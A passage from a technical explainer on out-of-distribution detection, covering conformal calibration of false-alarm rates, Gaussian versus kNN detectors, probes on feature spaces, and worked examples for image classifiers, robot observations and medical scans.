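The alternative is to score a calibration set of $n$ ID examples and compare each new input with them. The conformal p-value of an input with score $s$ is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores}\ge s}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags the input if $p\le\alpha$. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 5% target, this happens when at most 49 calibration scores are as high as the input's. The threshold is therefore the 50th highest score, which is the 951st smallest, and the detector flags anything above it.

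The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration scores and the new ID score would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, and 50 of them trigger an alarm, so the average false-alarm rate is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. In general, the average rate never exceeds $\alpha$, and if the scores have no ties it is at least $\alpha-1/(n+1)$ (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*).

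Calibration examples must not be in the reference set. In the earlier example with 200 reference examples in 100 dimensions, a threshold based on the reference scores would flag nearly every new input. The calibration examples should also be new to the network, because the features of its training images may be unusually typical. Tuning $k$ or the shrinkage on the calibration examples also makes the detector flag too many new inputs, but to a lesser extent.

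With $n$ calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A target false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 calibration scores, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the detector never raises an alarm.

### How far the realised rate can stray

The 5% figure is an average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that if the scores have no ties, the realised false-alarm rate follows a known distribution:

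$$\text{realised rate}\sim\text{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

For a 5% target, the middle 90% of calibration sets give these rates:

| Calibration scores | Realised false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With $n$ scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the spread of the realised rate relative to the target is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a lower target needs more scores to keep the same relative spread. With 1,600 scores and a 1% target, the realised rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

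*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) tests the formula on 530,000 photographs of house numbers. The researchers made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The distribution of the 53 measured rates closely matched the predicted one.

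The realised false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets of 1,000 scores. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) therefore sets thresholds that keep the rate below the target with high probability for the calibration set in use. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) does this by searching for a stricter cutoff. With 1,000 scores, moving the threshold from the 951st to the 960th smallest score keeps the realised rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. This lowers the average rate to 4.1%, but the detector catches somewhat fewer OOD inputs.

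This correction applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Adjusting the threshold later requires a larger correction that covers all possible thresholds at once. In an example by Bates and colleagues with 1,000 scores and 90% confidence, that correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

### What a wrong shape model costs

A threshold set on held-out data controls the average false-alarm rate even if the features aren't Gaussian. But a detector that wrongly assumes they are may catch fewer OOD inputs.

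In the earlier example of 1,024 features whose deviations share one random factor, the chi-square limit flags roughly 35% of ID inputs. Setting the threshold on held-out data brings false alarms back to 5%, but the FPR95 at that threshold is high, at about 70%.

The guarantee does not cover missed OOD inputs. A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy it, flagging 5% of ID inputs and only 5% of OOD inputs. Since kNN and Gaussian detectors get the same false-alarm guarantee from the same calibration step, the choice between them depends on how many OOD inputs each catches.

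An engineer who runs several detectors together has to calibrate the combination. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets separate 5% thresholds for an isolation forest, LOF and kNN, and accepts an input only if all three do. The guarantee covers each detector separately, so if their false alarms were independent, the combination would flag about 14% of ID inputs. A target of 1.67% for each detector would keep the combined false-alarm rate below 5% on average.

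### Classes with very different false-alarm rates

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of all ID inputs can still flag most of the inputs in one class. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set one threshold to accept 95% of ID images and measured the acceptance rate for each predicted class. For a kNN detector on a CIFAR-10 network, the rate ranged from 88.4% to 98.8%. On a network for 43 classes of German traffic signs, it ranged from 32.5% to 100%, so the detector rejected about two thirds of the images in one class.

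When the rate differs between classes, the overall rate also depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a class that the detector flags 67.5% of the time makes up 2% of the calibration set, and the overall rate is 5%. If that class grows to 10% of the inputs and the other classes keep their proportions, the overall rate doubles to about 10%, even though the inputs within each class look the same as before.

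As a remedy, Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, which raised the lowest acceptance rate for traffic signs to 93.3%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the thresholds don't seem to have been tested on new images. On CIFAR-10, the acceptance rate for every class was between 94.9% and 95.0%, whereas chance alone would spread the rates on new images by about a percentage point. The effect on detection was mixed. The share of OOD images that kNN missed rose from 49% to 61% for the traffic-sign network but fell from 77% to 71% for one of the CIFAR-100 networks.

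Setting a separate threshold for each class also leaves less calibration data for each threshold. Ten thousand images spread evenly over 100 classes leave 100 per class, so the actual error rate for one class can easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. For rare classes, a shared threshold may be the only practical option.

### Drift and outliers in the calibration set

Exchangeability fails when ID inputs change after calibration. If ID scores follow a normal distribution and a new camera raises them all by half a standard deviation, a 5% false-alarm rate rises to 12.6%.

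*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes weighting the calibration examples to match the new inputs. If night-time photographs make up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of current inputs, each night-time photograph gets a weight of 4 and each daytime photograph a weight of 2/3. This requires knowing how the inputs have changed, and it can't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration set.

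A fresh calibration set is simpler, but recent inputs may include OOD examples, which usually make the detector raise too few alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration examples are OOD and score higher than all the others. The 951st smallest score is then the 20th highest of the 970 in-distribution scores, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 2.1%. With 50 or more such OOD examples, the threshold lies above every in-distribution score in the calibration set, and the detector raises almost no alarms.

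Outliers in the calibration set raise the false-alarm rate only if they tend to score low, as a cluster of blank images would if the reference set also contained them. A bound by Bashari and colleagues implies that 100 low-scoring outliers among 1,000 calibration examples can raise an average rate of 5% to at most about 5.6%.

They also compared ways of cleaning the calibration set, using CIFAR-10 as ID data, six OOD datasets and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. For each of three contamination levels, the table shows the actual false-alarm rate and the number of outliers caught relative to an uncleaned set.

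| Calibration set | False alarms, 1% bad | False alarms, 3% bad | False alarms, 5% bad | Caught, 1% bad | Caught, 3% bad | Caught, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 2.79 | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked by hand | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.79 |

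Removing the highest scores without checking them also removes genuine inputs, which lowers the threshold too far. The detection rate is then high, but there are up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as intended. Checking the 50 highest-scoring examples and removing only the real outliers worked almost as well as using a perfectly clean set. Checking 50 random examples instead failed completely, because 50 scores are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

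### What 10,000 inputs look like

Suppose a detector processes 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. The average FPR95 figures that Müller and Hein measured on ImageNet networks were 34.9% for the normalised Gaussian detector and 48.9% for kNN, which give the following results:

| | Normalised Gaussian | kNN |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs caught, of 100 | 65 | 51 |
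| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are OOD | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| OOD share of accepted inputs | 0.37% | 0.52% |

The better detector catches 14 more OOD inputs, but about nine in ten alarms are false with either one. If a person has to review each alarm, the false-alarm rate affects the workload more than the choice of detector does. A threshold set from 1,000 calibration scores is also uncertain, and could easily produce anywhere from 390 to 610 false alarms.

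The share of alarms that are correct depends on the proportion of OOD inputs. If 10% of the inputs were OOD, the Gaussian detector would catch 651 of them with 450 false alarms, so most alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the false alarms in the original example to 99, but FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector would still catch at that threshold.

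When inputs arrive in batches, an engineer can instead limit the average share of alarms that are false to a chosen level $q$. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of the $m$ inputs in a batch, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $jq/m$, and flags the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the false share averages at most $q$, where a batch with no alarms counts as zero.

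This takes a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so for 10,000 inputs and $q=10\%$ the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. A detector that catches only 65 of the 100 OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore usually flag nothing. With 10,000 calibration scores, the procedure can flag as few as 10 inputs.

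## Comparing candidates and deciding for a given model

A detector can catch OOD inputs only if their features differ from those of ID inputs. On some networks they don't differ, so it is worth checking this before comparing Gaussian and kNN detectors.

### Checking whether the features carry the signal

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials from their crystal structure. These networks output a number, such as a refractive index, so their training doesn't pull the features into class clusters. For each test, Yu and colleagues split the materials by a rule, such as whether a material contains carbon, then trained the network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as OOD. Five properties, four network designs and up to 15 rules gave 264 settings.

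All the detectors did little better than guessing. The best mean AUROC was 0.531, from a score based on the single most similar training example. A kNN score with $k=20$ averaged 0.512 and a Gaussian mixture averaged 0.513. Their FPR95 was 94.0% and 93.5% respectively, compared with 95% for random flagging.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that separate ID from OOD feature vectors, on labelled examples of both. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network, which can also detect OOD inputs that surround the ID data. A probe shows whether the features contain usable information, but it can't replace a detector because it needs OOD examples for training.

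For refractive index and shear modulus (resistance to twisting), the linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.60 and came close to 1 in some settings, while the 15 detectors averaged 0.52, so the features contained information that the detectors did not pick up. For the other three properties, the probe averaged between 0.49 and 0.50. If a probe with enough examples can't separate the two groups, a different score on the same features is unlikely to help, and the engineer needs another layer, another network or different training.

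A probe can succeed where a detector fails because the probe uses labels to learn which direction is informative. In the simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, random variation in 1,999 uninformative dimensions obscures a large shift along the only informative one. A linear probe that has learned the right direction still separates the groups almost perfectly.

Two details weaken the contrast between failing detectors and uninformative features. The 0.08 gap for the first two properties is between the probe and the average detector, and the best detector came within 0.04 of the probe. The phonon frequency task also had only about 98 test materials per group, which is few for training a probe on up to 256 features.

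The result for bulk modulus (resistance to compression) needs independent confirmation. For all four network designs, the average prediction errors on ID and OOD materials differed by at most 0.001, even though the networks had not trained on the OOD groups. For shear modulus, the OOD error was 25% to 32% higher. Yu and colleagues suggest that bulk modulus depends on coarse properties such as density, so the network can discard the details that distinguish the groups. But the same pattern would also appear if both groups were random samples of the same materials.

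An engineer can run this test with a few hundred examples of a likely OOD input, but must score the probe on examples it didn't train on. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows the AUROC that chance alone produces. A good result for one kind of OOD input is only weak evidence about other kinds.

The choice of detector also depends on its purpose. Yu and colleagues ranked predictions by anomaly score and discarded those with the most abnormal inputs first. A kNN score closed 36% of the gap between discarding at random and discarding the worst predictions first, and the Gaussian mixture closed 34%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bad predictions should measure how well each candidate filters them out, because a detector with an AUROC near 0.5 may still help.

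### Predicting good detectors from the geometry of the features

A probe needs OOD examples, which may not exist yet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict which detectors would work from the ID features alone. They used measures of neural collapse, which often appears late in classifier training. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the output layer's weights line up with those means.

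One of their eight measures compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, $C$ is the number of classes and $+$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Lower values mean stronger collapse. For two one-dimensional classes centred on 0 and 10 with standard deviation 1, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance of the class means is 25, so the measure is 0.02. If the centres are only 2 apart, it rises to 0.5.

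Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks (an older convolutional design) trained in three ways, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The ID data were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For each pair of models, they calculated how much the models differed in their collapse measures and in their rankings of the 22 scores. The correlation between these two differences was 0.62, 0.63 and 0.37 for the three kinds of VGG-13 training and 0.70 for the transformers. It remained significant after they controlled for performance on ID data.

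Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used the VGG-13 results to train a simple model for each score, which predicts from the collapse measures whether that score will be among the best. Applied to ResNet-18 networks, these models produced a shortlist of about eight scores per network. They judged each shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. AUGRC summarises how often a detector accepts an input that the classifier gets wrong, across all thresholds. The table gives the average regret, with AUGRC multiplied by 1,000.

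| OOD inputs | Predicted shortlist | Best single score | Random shortlist of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

Regret was 55% to 80% lower than with the best single score, but much of that reduction comes from comparing eight attempts with one. Compared with a random shortlist of the same size, regret was 36% lower for near and middle inputs and 65% lower for far ones.

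The user still has to choose from the shortlist. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the shortlist of nine scores included the best one, so the shortlist's regret was zero. Picking one of the nine at random would have given an average regret of 3.5. Always using CTM, a score that compares an input with typical features of the classes, would have given zero regret.

The advantage mostly disappeared on other kinds of network. On 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists had an average regret of 1.05, compared with 1.25 for random ones. On fine-tuned transformers, the random shortlists had lower regret, at 2.08 compared with 3.01 for the predicted ones. The collapse measures therefore seem useful for choosing a detector only when the networks are closely related and convolutional. They also can't be used to choose between a Gaussian and plain kNN, because plain kNN wasn't among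 the 22 scores.

### Detectors that combine the families or sit between them

If neither family clearly wins, an engineer can combine them. *COMBOOD* adds a kNN term to a Gaussian one. With the sign flipped so that higher means more abnormal, its score is

$$s=\sqrt{D}\,\log r_k(z)-\log\mathcal N\big(v;\hat\mu,\hat\Sigma+C I\big)$$

Here $r_k(z)$ is the kNN distance in the $D$-dimensional normalised features. The vector $v$ holds the smallest and largest inputs to each activation layer, transformed to make their distributions more symmetric. The constant $C$ stabilises the covariance, much as shrinkage does.

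Adding the two terms treats the two sets of features as independent, so it double-counts evidence that appears in both. The weight $\sqrt D$ is also a choice. With 512 normalised features, the kNN density formula would multiply the logarithm of the distance by 511, while COMBOOD multiplies it by about 23. The smaller weight would be right if the features had an effective dimension of about 23.

In COMBOOD's own tests on the OpenOOD image benchmarks, the combination beat the ordinary Mahalanobis detector in every comparison and kNN in most. But COMBOOD uses $C=1$, a value chosen after comparing AUROCs on test sets, so the results may be slightly better than a new user would get.

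*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* divides each class into clusters and stores the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. These ranges form a box. A new input's score is the number of features outside their range, for the best-fitting box $b$ of the predicted class:

$$s(z)=\min_b\sum_j \mathbf 1\{z_j\notin[L_{bj},U_{bj}]\}$$

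The method doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, but it ignores correlations within a box. If the ID data run along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(10,10)$, a single box also contains the empty corner $(0,10)$, so a point there scores zero. Using more clusters shrinks the empty corners but leaves fewer examples in each cluster.

Box size also depends on the number of examples. A new value from the same distribution as $n$ stored ones falls outside their range with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 1,000 features, an ordinary new member of a 99-example cluster therefore falls outside about 20 ranges, compared with 2 for a 999-example cluster, so members of small clusters look more abnormal. A single bad reference example can also widen a range greatly. The method's developers report robust separation of ID and OOD inputs on image benchmarks, but its performance on other data remains an open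 question.

ViM uses PCA to find the linear subspace spanned by the main directions of the ID features, and measures how far an input's features lie from it. It then appends that distance to the classifier's outputs as the output for an extra class. This assumes that ID features lie close to the subspace and that the classifier's outputs are informative.

Independent comparisons suggest that ViM's value depends on the network. In the tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, ViM was among the best scores on fine-tuned transformers for several near and far OOD datasets. In the ResNet-18 example, it did worse than the score based on the highest class probability. Yu and colleagues could use only the distance part of ViM because their networks have no class outputs, and that part had a mean AUROC of 0.509.

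### Gaussian mixtures and kNN on a robot

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) tests both families on robot observations without class labels. It adds a detector to two models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The detector reduces the features to 64 dimensions with PCA and scores them with a Gaussian mixture or the distance to the nearest neighbour. Before each task, a small network turns the score into a decision to act, reason further or refuse.

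With the same image features, the mixture reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.3% on one control model and 85.9% on the other, compared with 73.9% and 74.6% for the nearest-neighbour score. Adding the instruction's features raised the mixture's F1 scores to 85.8% and 87.5%, but Izzo and colleagues didn't test the nearest-neighbour score on that combination.

The ten-point gap probably overstates the mixture's advantage. Izzo and colleagues chose three components by checking performance on successful and failed robot runs, but fixed $k$ at 1. They also created the "reason further" cases by blending the features of successes and failures, so part of the F1 score appears to depend on feature vectors that did not come from robot observations.

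The experiment still shows that a mixture can work well with limited data. The mixture with combined features reached an F1 score of 76% when trained on about 640 examples and 83% with about 3,200. The nearest-neighbour score became much worse with only 64 examples.

### How a comparison can mislead

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the normalised Mahalanobis score beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 networks, 61% on fine-tuned transformers and 83% on ImageNet models. A test of normalised kNN against a plain Gaussian therefore can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of normalisation. Yu and colleagues state that they normalised the features for kNN but don't say whether they did so for the mixture, so their near tie is weak evidence about how parametric and non-parametric detectors compare.

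Tuning a detector on the test data inflates its measured performance. Suppose an engineer tries ten values of $k$ that are all equally good, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error of 0.02. The best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is. In practice the errors are correlated, so the bias is smaller, but it can still exceed the difference between two detectors. To reduce this bias, the engineer can tune on one kind of OOD input and report results on others, or tune on artificial outliers, as Sun and colleagues did. Both detectors should get the same number of tuning attempts.

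**ID images in the OOD test set.** If 10% of the OOD test images actually show ID classes, even a perfect detector accepts about 95% of those, so its FPR95 is about 9.5%. Two detectors with true FPR95 values of 30% and 40% would appear to have 36.5% and 45.5%. The ranking can also change, because when a detector wrongly rejects unusual ID images in this set, the rejections count as correct. Looking through the images that both detectors accept is a quick way to find mislabeled ones.

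It is better to report results for each OOD dataset separately than to average them, and to give most weight to the datasets that resemble what the deployed model will receive. On one set of CIFAR-100 transformers, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found eight scores tied for best when they divided the OOD data into only two groups, near and far. When they separated a middle group from the far one, one score led in the middle group and two others in the far group. Yu and colleagues warn that a few easy rules, such as whether a material contains oxygen, can raise an average without any improvement elsewhere.

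Small test sets add random error to these comparisons. With 300 OOD images, an FPR95 of 40% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Counting the images on which the two detectors disagree gives a more sensitive comparison. If the first detector catches 45 images that the second misses, and the second catches 25 that the first misses, the difference is 20, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{45+25}\approx 8.4$. A difference of 2.4 standard errors is reasonable evidence that the first detector is better on this kind of image.

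### An image classifier with 1,000 examples per class

Suppose the classifier has 20 classes and 768 features. Keeping 100 images per class out of training gives 2,000 for calibration, enough to keep a target false-alarm rate of 5% between about 4.2% and 5.8%. The other 18,000 images form the reference set.

The first choice is a Mahalanobis detector with normalised features and a shared covariance. With about 23 examples per feature, estimation error reduces its separation by only about 2%. Separate covariances would each be estimated from 900 examples for 768 features, and the detector would keep only about 38% of its separation. Müller and Hein's results on ImageNet networks also favour the shared-covariance detector over kNN.

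The number of classes matters as much as the number of examples in each. With only two classes, the shared covariance would be estimated from 1,800 examples and keep about 76% of the separation, so it would need shrinkage.

The fallback is kNN on the same normalised features, with $k$ chosen on artificial outliers. Switching to it would be justified if quantile plots show separate clusters inside several classes, which normalisation can't repair, or if kNN catches clearly more of the OOD images the classifier is likely to receive, with both detectors prepared and tuned the same way. If the fit checks show that feature lengths already match the Gaussian model's predictions, the plain Mahalanobis score is also worth including in the comparison.

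### Unlabelled robot observations with several modes

Suppose a robot has completed 300 normal runs of reaching, carrying or waiting, with no labels for these modes and no recorded failures. Frames from the same run are nearly identical, so if a run has frames in both the reference and calibration sets, its calibration frames will have near copies in the reference set, and the threshold will be far too low.

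Each run should therefore go entirely to the reference set or entirely to the calibration set. With ten frames from each run, 240 runs give 2,400 reference observations and the other 60 give 600 calibration observations. Those 600 carry less information than 600 independent observations would, so the usual formula understates the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate.

kNN is the first choice here, after PCA to about 64 dimensions. It needs no decision about the number of modes, and it copes with modes that form curves rather than compact clusters. Allowing at most one neighbour from each run prevents a single strange run from making itself look normal. With this rule, $k=10$ means that ten different runs must have come close to the new observation. A genuine mode that appears in fewer than ten runs would then cause false alarms.

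The fallback is a Gaussian mixture with shrinkage. With three components of equal size, each has 800 observations for 64 dimensions, and the mixture keeps about 96% of the separation. With ten, each has 240, and the mixture keeps about 86%. Both percentages are overestimates because the frames within a run are so similar.

Izzo and colleagues' results favour the mixture, but they used failed runs to help choose the number of components. Without failed runs, the engineer can choose the number that gives the highest likelihood on held-out runs. Once some failures have been recorded, the engineer should switch to the mixture if it catches more of them than the neighbour search does, with $k$ tuned as carefully as the number of components. Another reason to switch would be that the robot has too little memory or time for a neighbour search.

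### 300 medical scans with 768 features

If the hospital holds out 100 of the 300 scans for calibration, the other 200 vary in at most 199 of the 768 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. An ordinary Mahalanobis detector needs that inverse, so it won't work here, whatever the shape of the data.

The first choice is kNN on normalised features, with $k$ around 10. The raw-feature results in the liver study by Woodland and colleagues also favour kNN. The distance to the mean of the reference scans is a useful baseline, since kNN adds little if this distance works equally well.

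A fallback is to reduce the features to ten components with PCA and use a Mahalanobis detector on those. This leaves 20 scans per dimension, and the detector keeps about 97% of its separation. Shrinkage on all 768 features is also worth testing because it keeps the directions that PCA discards. The two kinds of detector performed about equally well after PCA in the liver study, so the fallback may do just as well.

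The choice should change if the PCA version catches more problem scans in a set that was not used to choose the number of components. With only 10 problem scans and 20 good ones, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.08, so a small lead is weak evidence. Until more scans are available, it is reasonable to choose the version that is easier to explain and maintain.

With only 100 calibration scans, the threshold is just as uncertain. The calibration scans must come from patients who appear in neither the network's training data nor the reference set. If the network was trained on all 300 scans, the hospital needs calibration scans from new patients.

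With so few scans, a radiologist can inspect the 20 most unusual reference scans, which is safer than trimming them automatically. If both detectors still score near 0.5, as they did on the CT network in the liver study, the next step is to train a probe on known problem scans or use features from another network.
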